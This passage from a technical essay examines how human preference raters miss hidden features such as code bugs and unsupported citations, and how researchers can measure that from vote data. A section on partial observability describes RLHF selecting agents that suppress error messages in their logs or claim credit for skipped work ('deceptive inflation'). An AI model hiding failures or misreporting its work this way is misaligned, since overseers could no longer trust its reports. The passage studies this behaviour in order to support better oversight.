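For α = 0.05 and δ = 1, this gives a minimum of 52 labels when β is 0.25 and 13 when β is 0.5, so doubling attention cuts the minimum to a quarter. No method can succeed with fewer, and a simple majority vote needs about 170 labels at β = 0.25 and about 40 at β = 0.5. When β is zero, no number of labels is enough. Xing extends the result to learning a whole reward function, where the limit depends on the sum of β² over the labels. When the log-odds are small, sixteen labels from raters with a β of 0.25 are about as informative as one from a rater with a β of 1.

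This also changes which pairs are worth labelling. In an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a label is most informative when the vote on a pair is close to even, which would suggest collecting more labels there. But if the vote is even because nobody checked, further labels are random and reveal nothing about the answers.

### Two checks against data

Xing looked for loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The test compares models rather than single answers, so each pair pools votes from many people on many requests. The data contain 57,477 comparisons among 64 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from 2023. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

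The cyclic share, the part of the variation in the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce, was 4.2%. Random voting produces some loops, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. The average share in the simulations was 2.5%, and the probability of a share as large as the real one was 0.008. The votes are therefore slightly more inconsistent than chance would explain. In practice, using the best scores instead of the actual vote rates loses only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for noise.

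The result is also somewhat fragile. Ties made up 31% of the original comparisons, and counting each as half a win for both sides raises the p-value to 0.06. The excess is no longer significant if Xing also includes pairs with few votes. As Xing acknowledges, the loops could come from pooling different people and requests, or from the website's choice of pairs, rather than from attention that varies from one comparison to the next.

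Pooling can easily have this effect. In the earlier group, a quarter of raters check everything and the rest check nothing. If they compare three answers that look alike but differ on the hidden feature by one unit at each step, the pooled log-odds are 0.39 for each one-unit comparison. A consistent set of scores would need 0.77 for the two-unit comparison, but the pooled votes give only 0.49, even though each rater individually follows a consistent score.

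For the other check, Xing needed data with a known true difference between the options. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, showed people a tilted bar and then asked them repeatedly which of two other bars was closer to it in angle. The experimenters chose the angles, so they knew the right answer and how large the difference was. They also recorded how long each decision took and where people looked.

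Across 31,854 decisions by 25 people about which of two bars was closer to a target, a one-step increase in the difference between the bars' distances raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 to 2.70, depending on the person. This sixfold range could reflect eyesight and effort as well as attention, and Xing's β combines all of them. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally far from the target, and 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, although people may also look longer at a bar they have already begun to favour.

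Xing cautions that judging angles differs from judging preferences, and that response time itself depends on how difficult the decision is. A more important limitation for hidden features is that both bars were in plain view, so slow decisions mostly indicated small differences. A rater who skims a tidy but buggy program may choose it in a few seconds, and her speed would look like a strong, well-founded preference. The experiment shows that response time contains information that choices lack, but not that it can be used to distinguish close pairs from pairs with a hidden difference.

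### When the rater cannot see the feature at all

In all these cases a rater could find the hidden feature with enough effort. But an assistant that uses software tools may do part of its work where the rater cannot see it at all. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, which it calls partial observability. The rater sees only a record of what the system did, such as a log file. She assigns a probability to each thing that might have produced the record and judges the record by its expected value. The inattentive rater's formula reduces to this when her attention share is zero.

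Ordinary RLHF then trains the policy to produce records that look good. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software and a human who reads its log. In one task, the agent has installed a graphics driver and can try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips. It can log any failure or use a command that suppresses error messages. In another task, the agent has installed Python and can try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. With normal settings, the log shows nothing when NumPy installs successfully. A more verbose setting logs everything, but the human finds the extra text annoying.

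The table applies their formulas to one case of each task. Every attempt succeeds half the time, and not trying has a true value of zero. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the human thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or did not try. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the agent installed it.

| Task | What the agent does | True value | Value as the human judges it |
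|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Tries and logs any failure | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| CUDA | Tries and hides any failure | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| CUDA | Does not try | 0 | −3.0 |
| NumPy | Tries with normal logging | 2.0 | −0.25 |
| NumPy | Tries with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| NumPy | Does not try | 0 | 0.5 |

RLHF selects the policy with the highest value in the last column. For CUDA, that policy hides failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the policy looks better to the human than the truly best policy does, and that she overestimates its results by more on average. The term does not imply that the system intends to deceive. For NumPy, RLHF selects verbose logging, which is an example of overjustification. The human underestimates the results by less than she would under the truly best policy, but the true value is lower because the agent spends effort proving that it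 did the work.

The human's beliefs determine which failure occurs. If she thought a silent log meant a 90% chance that the agent had installed NumPy, not trying would look worth 4.5, and RLHF would select an agent that gets credit for an installation it skipped. For CUDA, honest logging would look better than hiding only if she put the probability of a hidden failure above five sixths.

Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Suppose each sequence of events always produces the same record, and the policies that look best are not truly the best. Switching from a truly best policy to one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the difference between them must grow. That difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the overestimate has risen (deceptive inflation), the underestimate has fallen (overjustification),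 or both.

A developer who knew exactly what the human believed on seeing each record could try to correct for those beliefs. In the NumPy task, the correction would recover the true values, up to a constant that doesn't affect the choice of policy. A silent log could mean that the agent installed NumPy quietly or did not try. But the value of not trying depends on steps that also occur in sequences with distinctive logs, so the developer can work it out from the human's other judgements. The developer can then use her judgement of the silent log to work out the value of a quiet success.

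The same correction fails in the CUDA task. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that suppresses errors, so the rater's votes depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks them equally likely, adding 100 to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the other would not change any vote. A policy trained on the altered values could have a strong incentive to use the suppressing command. Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable changes the ambiguity. They show that feedback determines the true values, up to a constant added to all of them, when no other undetectable change is possible. According to *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), the ambiguity does not depend on the true values, so a developer with a model of the rater's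 beliefs could in principle check for it before collecting any votes.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated human in four versions of the two tasks. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained. They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the developer's model of the human's beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values. But the two tasks have few possible events, and real raters do not assign a probability to every hidden step of a long piece of work. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the features that matter to them, which would bring the problem closer to estimating m.

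### Measurements that would separate the two

Xing's formula is a straight line, so two points determine it, and Kristensen and Zhu give the calculation. Suppose two pairs of answers look alike to raters but have known true differences of 0 and 2, and the log-odds are 0.3 and 0.8. Then β is (0.8 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.25 and the default is 0.3. This works only if β and the default are the same for both pairs, so the pairs should differ in the hidden feature but not in anything a rater sees at a glance.

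The calculation also requires knowing how much the responses in each pair differ in value, not just in number of bugs. If one pair differs by two bugs and the other by none, the slope gives β times the value of a bug, which still doesn't separate inattention from indifference. Researchers therefore have to measure how much the same raters care about a bug they know about, for instance by telling them about it in an experiment.

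When the rater cannot see the work at all, Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements of the record with fewer expensive ones in which the rater sees everything. They also suggest letting the rater ask the system what it did, but this helps only if she can rely on the answers.

Response time is much cheaper to collect. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes it as essentially free and cites research that links it to the strength of a preference. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) report that adding response times let a reward model adapt to new raters where choices alone had failed. But their result concerns a different problem, because the raters in their theory notice every feature. The failure they prove is for a simple one-layer model that has to infer a new rater's tastes from examples. With enough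 data, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit could still recover those tastes from choices alone. When raters miss a feature, response time may suggest which votes to recheck, but a developer still needs someone to run the program or open the cited source to learn what the raters missed.

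## Scoring the hidden feature without relying on the raters

To show underpricing, an analyst needs to score each answer for the hidden feature, by running the program or opening the cited source. Weights are per unit of a feature, so the analyst has to know how much of the feature each answer contained. The score must also be independent of the raters. If the rater who chose the shop owner's buggy program also graded both programs for correctness, she would probably give the buggy one full marks. Her grades would then match her vote, and she would appear to have taken correctness fully into account.

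### Citations

To score citations, a researcher splits the answer into factual claims, pairs each claim with its cited source, downloads the source, and has a person or a model judge whether it supports the claim.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, did something close to this on a large scale. They put 11,200 questions from 28 communities on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange to ten AI models with web search. The 112,000 responses contained 1,271,046 pairs of citing text and source. For each citation, the team took a passage of one or two sentences rather than a single claim. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compared the passage with the source and rated it on five levels: supported, missing an important qualifier, contradicted or overstated, only loosely related, or without any support. The last two levels counted as failures, and 30.6% of the citations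 that the team could evaluate fell into them. A passage that contradicts its source falls into the third level, so a researcher studying misleading answers should count that level as a failure too.

A separate score measured whether the type of source suited the subject. A personal blog, for instance, is unsuitable for a medical question. 27.1% of citations failed on this score, and models that did well on one score often did badly on the other. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time, but 42.3% of its citations lacked support. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A reader would struggle to notice either failure. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but some cited the US National Institutes of Health and others cited marketing blogs.

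To check the judge, three people labelled 200 citations. The judge's agreement with their majority verdict had a Cohen's kappa of 0.858, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct verdicts across categories, was 0.918. If the corresponding 8.2% error rate applied equally to supported and unsupported citations, the true failure rate would be about 27% instead of 30.6%.

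Missing sources are a bigger problem. The team could not download the source for 37% of the pairs, mostly because forums and blogs block automated visitors, and further exclusions left 761,495 pairs. Seo and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds. That is plausible for unsuitable sources, since the missing pages are mostly of the less suitable types, but it does not follow for unsupported claims, which were common in GPT-5's answers even though it relied heavily on official sources. The rate of unsupported claims may also be inflated for OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity models, because the team took two sentences around each citation marker, which can include a claim the citation was never meant to cover. Anthropic and Google return the cited passage themselves, so part of the difference between companies may come from how the passages were extracted.

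Preference data needs one score per answer, which can be calculated in more than one way. For example, 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations lacked support, but with 12.7 citations per response, 62.9% of its responses contained at least one unsupported citation. A researcher should record both the share and the number of unsupported citations, along with the number of claims that have no citation. Otherwise, deleting the weakest citations would improve an answer's score. The same procedure works on answers that people have already voted on, such as those in the Search Arena dataset.

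### Code

Code needs several scores, because no single check covers correctness, security and ease of maintenance. A researcher can check correctness with hidden tests, which neither the AI system nor the raters have seen. The main weakness of these tests is that they cover only the cases somebody thought of. For example, a test that used only dates in early March would miss the shop owner's bug.

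Ordinary tests can miss many faulty solutions. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The new tests targeted code that the original tests never reached and deliberately faulty solutions. Among patches (changes to a program) from the top 30 AI systems, 19.78% of those that had passed the original tests failed the stronger ones. The leading system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

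Some of those rejections may be wrong. OpenAI points out in a post on coding evaluations that programmers often write tests to check one particular fix. Such tests can reject other valid solutions. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct had different code from the developer's patch. They also warn that tests written by a model may repeat the misreading of the problem that produced the faulty patch.

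Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked the stronger tests' results on 90 patches for the web framework Django. They reclassified eight of the 60 rejected patches as correct. In seven of these cases, the test required a detail that was not in the problem description, and in the other, the test was broken. They also reclassified three of the 30 accepted patches as wrong because each mishandled an input that the tests did not cover.

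The team then measured how well model judges recognise wrong patches. Three Claude 5.5 models, which could read the project and run their own tests, reviewed all 90 patches. At high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. At low effort, it accepted 37 of the wrong ones. The two smaller models also accepted more wrong patches at low effort. Shen and Zhang work for a company that makes a tool for such reviews, but their results do little to promote it, since every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. The true error rate could be lower, because a model that checked the 55 patches afterwards judged that 32 of them had failed a test of behaviour that the problem description did not require.

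Security scanners search code for known dangerous patterns, such as a password written into the program. They can miss flaws that depend on what the program is for, such as a web page that lets one customer read another's orders. They also raise warnings about harmless code, so a count of warnings is a rough score. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that developers accepted some AI-written changes that had triggered new warnings from the scanner Bandit, without any visible discussion of security. The developers may have overlooked the warnings or known them to be harmless. A model judge does well at the narrower task of deciding whether a reported flaw matches a known vulnerability. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), the judge agreed with two security annotators on 48 of 50 reports,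 though this does not measure how well it would judge flaws nobody has recorded.

Maintainability depends on how easily other programmers can understand and change the code, so it needs expert review. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. After an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automated tests, some for poor code quality and others because they did not work properly. The adjustment was large because the maintainers approved only 68% of the 47 human-written patches they also reviewed, all of which the projects had accepted years before. They had no automated tests to run during the review, so they could miss bugs as well as disagree about style.

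Model judges from 2024 and earlier were poor replacements for such experts. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) compared three of them with a human annotator on qualities other than correctness. Kappa was between 0.25 and 0.38, even when scores one point apart counted as agreement.

### Fine-print costs

The cost of an offer is easier to score, because the researcher can add it up. Suppose a user asks which internet plan to take. Answer A recommends a plan at $10 a month that rises to $25 after three months and has a $20 set-up fee, while Answer B recommends one at $20 a month with no other charges. A's plan is cheaper over three months ($50 versus $60) but more expensive over a year ($275 versus $240). Because the period determines which plan is cheaper, the researcher has to choose it before looking at the votes. For charges that depend on behaviour, such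 as late fees, the researcher also has to describe a customer and use the same one for both plans. If that customer pays late once every two years and A's plan charges $30 each time, its average yearly cost rises by $15.

Excluding the late fee, $120 of A's cost over the year comes from the advertised $10 a month, and the other $155 is in the fine print. A dollar adds the same amount to the user's bill wherever it appears, so raters who care about the bill should give both parts the same weight per dollar. Chetty and his colleagues had this benchmark for sales tax, but there is no such benchmark for the correctness of a program.

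The total still leaves out things such as the time it takes to cancel a plan, which can be an afternoon on the telephone, and any price changes the company makes after the assistant has answered.

### How a noisy score imitates inattention

Suppose raters are fully attentive to correctness and give it a weight of 1.0. The researcher's correctness score is right on average but contains random errors, so 60% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between answers and the rest from error (a reliability of 0.6). Two answers scored one point apart then differ in actual correctness by only 0.6 points on average. Raters respond to the real difference, so the researcher estimates a weight of roughly 0.6, which the curve in the Bradley-Terry formula lowers slightly further. Compared with an informed weight of 1.0, this looks like 40% inattention, even though the raters were fully attentive.

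A score can be less reliable for comparing two answers to the same request than for judging single answers. Both answers tend to be good if the request is easy and bad if it is hard, so the true difference between them is often small, while the scoring errors are as large as ever. If the true qualities of the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, a score with a reliability of 0.6 for single answers has a reliability of only 0.43 for the difference between them.

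Noise in the hidden feature's score also inflates the weight on any visible feature correlated with it. If the two features have equal variance, a correlation of 0.5 and true weights of 1, and the hidden feature's score has a reliability of 0.6, the estimated weights are about 0.53 for the hidden feature and 1.24 for the visible one. The formula for the inattentive rater gives the same weights when m is 0.53 and g is 0.5. Noise in the rater's impression and noise in the researcher's score have the same effect on the estimated weights, so we cannot tell from the votes whether the raters or the scorer missed the bugs.

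For a pass/fail score, the shrinkage factor is the share of good answers among those that passed minus the share among those that failed. If one patch in six is wrong, about 91% of the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 accepts at high effort are correct, compared with about 34% of those it rejects. The difference is 0.57, so using its verdicts as the score would shrink a true weight of 1.0 to about 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.77 for the citation judge with the error rates assumed earlier, so even a judge with a balanced accuracy above 90% could make attentive raters appear to give the feature almost a quarter less weight than they do.

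### When the scorer makes the raters' mistakes

Random errors in the scores make raters look less attentive to the hidden feature than they are. If the scorer is swayed by the same surface features as the raters, its errors can instead make inattentive raters look attentive. Suppose raters ignore correctness and choose only by tidiness, with a weight of 1. Tidiness and correctness have equal variance and are uncorrelated, but the scorer adds a point to its correctness score for every point of tidiness. An analysis using only this score would give correctness a weight of about 0.5, when the true weight is zero. Adding a separate measure of tidiness would bring the estimate back to zero, but researchers can only do this for surface features they have thought to measure.

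Model judges make such mistakes. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, inserted the comment "correct code" into programs without changing what they did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, recognised 79.3% of incorrect C++ programs as incorrect without the comment, but only 63.5% with it. Replacing the variable names with long random strings had a similar effect. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, changed the judge's instructions instead of the code. Distracting material lowered the accuracy of a GPT-based judge from 77.46% to 62.51% on one set of tasks.

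Neither experiment tested the newest models with tools for running code. Shen and colleagues did not vary how their patches looked, but they did see signs of skimming. Opus and Sonnet sometimes skipped their reasoning step, mostly at low effort, and accepted the patch every time they did.

### Repairing the score

Averaging repeated scores reduces random error. If one score has reliability ρ, the average of k scores with independent errors has reliability

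kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one score has a reliability of 0.6, averaging two raises it to 0.75 and averaging four raises it to 0.86. But averaging repeated scores from the same judge does little if it makes the same mistake each time. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches again at high effort, it changed none of its verdicts, even though it had accepted 45% of the wrong patches at that setting in the main study. Combining hidden tests, a different model and a human reviewer makes independent errors more likely.

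A researcher can find shared mistakes by having experts check a random sample of answers without seeing the votes or the original scores. The sample should include enough long and short answers, and enough tidy and untidy ones, to show whether the scorer's errors depend on appearance. The experts should also check cases where the scorer and the existing labels agree. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels because rechecking just the disagreements could only have moved labels in the reviewer's favour. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty, since agreement on 48 of 50 security reports is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 87% to 99%. METR's maintainers show that experts make errors too, so at least two experts should review some of the same answers.

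The researcher can correct the measured weight by dividing it by the estimated reliability. For example, a measured weight of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.6 give a corrected weight of 1.0. The result needs a range because the reliability is uncertain. A reliability of 0.5 would give a corrected weight of 1.2, and a reliability of 0.7 would give about 0.86. This division only works for random errors and a single feature. When errors depend on length or layout, the researcher can use the expert sample to predict each answer's true quality from both its score and its visible features, then use that prediction in place of the score.

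### The PRISM reanalysis

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzes PRISM, a public dataset of ratings collected in late 2023, and shows how much a conclusion about raters can depend on how researchers measure a feature. The analysis covers 1,396 participants who rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Participants first stated how important various attributes of an AI response were to them, on a scale from 0 to 100. Factuality averaged 88.7 and safety 80.5. In each conversation, up to four models then answered the same opening message, and the participant rated each response from 1 to 100. Afterwards, participants also scored their top-rated response on attributes such as factuality, safety and helpfulness.

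Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each response. Seven were text proxies, simple counts or calculations meant to stand for the attributes in the survey. The proxy for factuality counted numbers and capitalised words, and the one for safety counted phrases of caution. The other five features, including length, had no counterpart in the survey. The table gives the change in rating for a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, with the other features held fixed. It also gives the feature's association with an attribute as participants perceived it.

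| Feature | Rating points | Perceived attribute | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | Factuality | 0.09 |
| Relevance to the prompt (proxy for helpfulness) | 3.69 | Helpfulness | 0.01 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | Helpfulness | −0.05 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | Helpfulness | 0.07 |
| Coherence (proxy for coherence) | 1.58 | Coherence | 0.09 |
| Caution phrases (proxy for safety) | 0.05 | Safety | −0.01 |

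Participants perceived longer answers as more factual, so part of the reward for length may be a reward for factuality as they saw it. Caution phrases had almost no association with perceived safety, and the count of numbers and capitalised words had almost none with perceived factuality (0.01). These results therefore don't establish that people say they want safe, factual answers and then reward long ones.

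Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who stressed an attribute more also rewarded it more. They found no such link on average when they used text proxies: each standard deviation of extra importance changed the weight on the matching proxy by an average of 0.00 rating points across the seven attributes. The change was 0.33 points when the team combined all twelve features to predict how participants perceived each attribute, and 0.85 when it measured an attribute by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response. The link was specific to the attribute, because pairing each priority with the perceptions of a different attribute gave an average of −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairing analysed on its own.

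The team added this comparison after writing its analysis plan. Reliability may explain part of the rise, because other people's perceptions were averaged over many ratings of each model, while the combined text features predicted perceptions only weakly. Concrete requests also predicted ratings better than abstract priorities did. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, even though the team's software detected only about a fifth of such requests.

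The data were too sparse to reliably identify which participants cared most about a feature. Participants differed in how much they rewarded length, but the median participant had only six conversations. Across features, the weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had an average correlation of 0.02 with those estimated from the other half. Identifying attentive raters from their votes would take far more votes per person.

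A near-zero weight on a text proxy is therefore weak evidence that raters overlooked the attribute. They may have noticed it but cared little about it, or the proxy may have failed to measure it. The 0.85 is based on what other participants perceived, and they may all have been misled in the same way, so it does not show that raters noticed the facts either. Chen and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues, who found that people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. Nobody independently checked the facts in the PRISM responses for this analysis, so it cannot show whether participants rewarded answers for being right or for seeming right.

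## Estimating the feature's weight from existing votes

An analyst who has scored the hidden feature independently can estimate its weight by running a regression on existing answers and votes. This estimates the weight raters actually gave the feature, m·b in the earlier notation, rather than the informed weight b.

### The regression

For each pair, the analyst subtracts B's amount of each feature from A's and adds these differences to a Bradley-Terry model:

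log-odds of choosing A = position + (score of A's model − score of B's model) + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ might be the difference in length and d₂ the difference in the number of citations that support their claims. Fitting the regression finds the weights w₁ and w₂ that make the recorded votes most likely.

Analysts usually divide each difference by its standard deviation so that they can list features with different units side by side, but they have to convert the weights back before calculating a price. Suppose length has a standardised weight of 0.30 and supported citations 0.12, and the standard deviations of the differences are 150 words and two supported citations. The weight is then 0.20 per hundred words and 0.06 per supported citation, so the price of a supported citation is 30 words. The ratio of the standardised weights, 0.4, can't be used as the price because it also depends on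 how much the paired answers happened to differ in each feature.

The regression should include length because long answers contain more of almost everything. Suppose the true standardised weights are 0.30 for length and 0.10 for citations, and the differences in length and citations have a correlation of 0.6. Leaving length out would give an estimate of about 0.28 for citations, nearly three times the true weight. Controlling for length can also remove too much. Explaining what a source says takes words, so if raters reward the explanation, the regression will attribute some of its effect to length.

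The position term captures any habit of choosing the answer on the left. It matters most when one system's answers appear more often on one side, which random placement prevents.

Giving each model its own score in the regression accounts for unmeasured differences between models. In *Search Arena*, a dataset of votes on AI models with web search (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its comparisons when set to retrieve more web content and 57.6% at the medium setting. With more content it also cited more sources and wrote longer answers. If both settings shared one score, the regression could attribute other benefits of the extra content to citations. Separate scores prevent this. But if one model always supported its claims and the others never did, its score would include the value of support, and the regression could not estimate a weight for support.

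An analyst who does not hold other features fixed can credit a feature with wins that another feature caused. An older method, used in *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) to study votes on pairs of summaries, has this problem. It counted each characteristic of the winning summary as beating each characteristic of the loser, leaving out those the two shared. This method would count a win for the shop owner's tidy but buggy program as a win for "has a bug" over "is correct". A regression can separate the effect of tidiness from that of correctness if the data also contain tidy programs that work and untidy ones that don't.

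Even with every control included, the weights are correlations. A large weight may be due to something unmeasured that often occurs with the feature, and a weight near zero can have several causes, as with the text proxies in PRISM. The estimate is still useful to a developer because a reward model trained on the votes can learn the same correlation, whatever its cause.

### Citations in Search Arena

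Citations make a good test case because a reader can see how many there are but not whether they support the claims. Between March and May 2025, visitors to the Search Arena website asked their own questions, compared answers from two anonymous models and cast 12,652 votes. They could click on any citation.

To score support, Miroyan and colleagues sampled about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request. A Gemini model checked the citations against the cited pages and labelled each one as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. They then added the number of citations with each label to the regression. In the table below, the first two weights come from the full set of votes and the others from this sample of about 800 conversations. The odds ratio is e raised to the power of the weight, and the last column gives the chance that an answer wins when it is one unit ahead on that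 feature and equal on everything else.

| Feature | Weight | Odds ratio | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 1.40 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 1.23 | 55% |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 1.31 | 57% |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | | |

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. The two weights are close, but 800 conversations cannot show that they are equal. The team plots intervals around the weights without giving their limits in numbers. If every conversation produced a clear vote and each feature had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error would be roughly 2/√800, or 0.07. The 95% interval would then run from 0.15 to 0.42 for supporting citations and from 0.13 to 0.41 for irrelevant ones. If the two errors are independent,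 the gap between the weights could be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.21. Supporting citations might therefore have a weight of 0.37 and irrelevant ones 0.17, which would mean that users noticed the difference fairly well.

The result for contradicting citations is harder still to interpret, because Miroyan and colleagues do not report how many there were. Suppose the two answers differed by one contradicting citation in only 40 of the 800 conversations. The standard error would be about 0.32, so even if each contradiction cut an answer's odds of winning by 40%, the analysis would miss the effect about two times in three. Without the count, we cannot treat the lack of a significant effect as evidence that users overlook contradictions.

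Another problem is that the regression uses normalised differences, so its weights do not give the value of one citation. If the number of supporting citations typically differed by four between answers and the number of irrelevant ones by two, the same weights would make each irrelevant citation worth almost twice as much as a supporting one (0.14 against 0.07). An analyst who wants the value of support itself should enter the total number of citations and the number that support their claims, both as plain counts. The weight on the second count is then the extra credit an answer gets when a citation supports its claim.

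Length may also explain part of both weights. A longer answer has room for more citations of both kinds, and the team does not say whether it controlled for length in this regression. Suppose users cared only about length, with its weight of 0.334, and each kind of citation had a correlation of 0.6 with length and 0.2 with the other kind. Both kinds would then get a weight of about 0.17, more than half of what the team found. Errors by the Gemini model would also bring the two weights closer, because it would label some irrelevant citations as supporting and some supporting ones as irrelevant.

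Some of the irrelevant citations may have been useful to users. Miroyan and colleagues found that these citations included loosely related sources, which a user might welcome as further reading, and cases where the claim went slightly beyond the source. The analysis therefore gives reason to suspect that users undervalue citation support, but does not establish it.

These weights are averages, and they vary by task. Length had a weight of only 0.156 when users wanted a single fact, less than half its overall weight. The number of citations mattered most for requests for analysis and had no significant effect for practical guidance. Answers citing Wikipedia did slightly worse (a weight of −0.071), but after reading some of the rejected answers, the team suspected that the articles were too broad or out of date for the question. A reward model could still learn to penalize Wikipedia citations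 on questions where Wikipedia is the best source.

### Researchers judging scientific answers

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found that researchers preferred answers with fewer citations. Most of their data come from SciArena, where 102 researchers compared AI answers to questions about the scientific literature and could open the sources. Removing ties and answers without citations left 12,249 comparisons involving 23 models.

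They used a mixed-effects regression. Votes on the same model's answers, or on questions in the same subject, tend to be alike. An ordinary regression treats every vote as independent, so it can make the weights look more certain than they are. A mixed-effects regression gives each group its own offset and, where the data allow, its own weight for each feature. It assumes these group values follow a normal distribution around a common average, which keeps the estimates for groups with few votes close to that average. The offsets for the 23 models ranked them in nearly the same order as SciArena's leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

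Hou and colleagues report effects as changes in the probability of winning rather than in log-odds. An answer one standard deviation ahead in the diversity of its sources was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 3.5. An answer one standard deviation ahead in the number of citations was 3.5 points less likely to win, with an interval from 1.8 to 5.3. Search Arena's weight of 0.209 for the number of citations corresponds to a gain of about 5 points.

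Part of the disagreement comes from the regressions holding different variables fixed. Hou and colleagues measure diversity by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Eight citations to eight papers score 3, while eight citations split evenly between two papers score 1. With diversity held fixed, more citations largely means citing the same papers again. The Search Arena regression on the number of citations did not include diversity, so it treated new and repeated sources alike. This difference does not fully explain the disagreement, because an answer one standard deviation ahead on both citation count and diversity would still lose about 1.8 points in SciArena.

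The tasks also differed. In SciArena both models wrote from the same retrieved documents, so a longer list of citations could not be a sign of a better search, while in Search Arena each model did its own searching. Someone asking which laptop to buy may take many links as a sign of thoroughness. A researcher may find a paragraph full of names and dates tiring to read, and may recognise a paper in her field without opening it.

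Access to the sources is a less convincing explanation, since both groups could open them. One group may have opened them more often, but neither regression includes this. Hou and colleagues did not score whether the citations supported the claims. Their results therefore show that researchers did not simply reward more citations, but leave open whether researchers noticed unsupported ones.

SciArena also shows that length can't always serve as the unit for measuring other features' weights. The estimated effect of length was −1.2 points, with an interval from −3.4 to 1.0, and dividing another weight by one that could be zero or negative gives a meaningless ratio. An analyst would need to use a different visible feature, such as the amount of content that the other answer lacks, which added 4.2 points.

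### Mismatched references

In 169 comparisons from another dataset, ResearchQA, Hou and colleagues could also count mismatches between the inline citations and the reference list, such as a citation to source [7] when the list ends at [6]. An answer with one standard deviation more mismatches than its rival was 10.1 points less likely to win, with an interval from 3.2 to 17.0. As in SciArena, the raters, here 31 PhD-level annotators, preferred answers with more diverse citations (+11.7 points) but fewer citations overall (−6.5 points).

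A rater can see a mismatch between the citations and the reference list without leaving the page, so the penalty for mismatches is a penalty for a visible feature. She has to open a source and read the relevant part to find out that it does not support a claim. An answer whose citations all match its reference list can still have no support for any of its claims. A sensible rater may suspect from a missing reference that the model invented others too, but this will not help her when an unsupported claim has a matching reference.

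The estimate is also uncertain. All 169 comparisons were between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression has no term for which model wrote each answer. If one model made more mismatches and raters disliked its answers for another reason, the regression would attribute that dislike to the mismatches. The same problem could affect the estimate for length, which was worth 21.4 points here but had no clear effect in SciArena. An analyst could check this by adding a variable for the model, although with so few comparisons it might be hard to separate its effect from those of mismatches and length.

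### Model judges on the same comparisons

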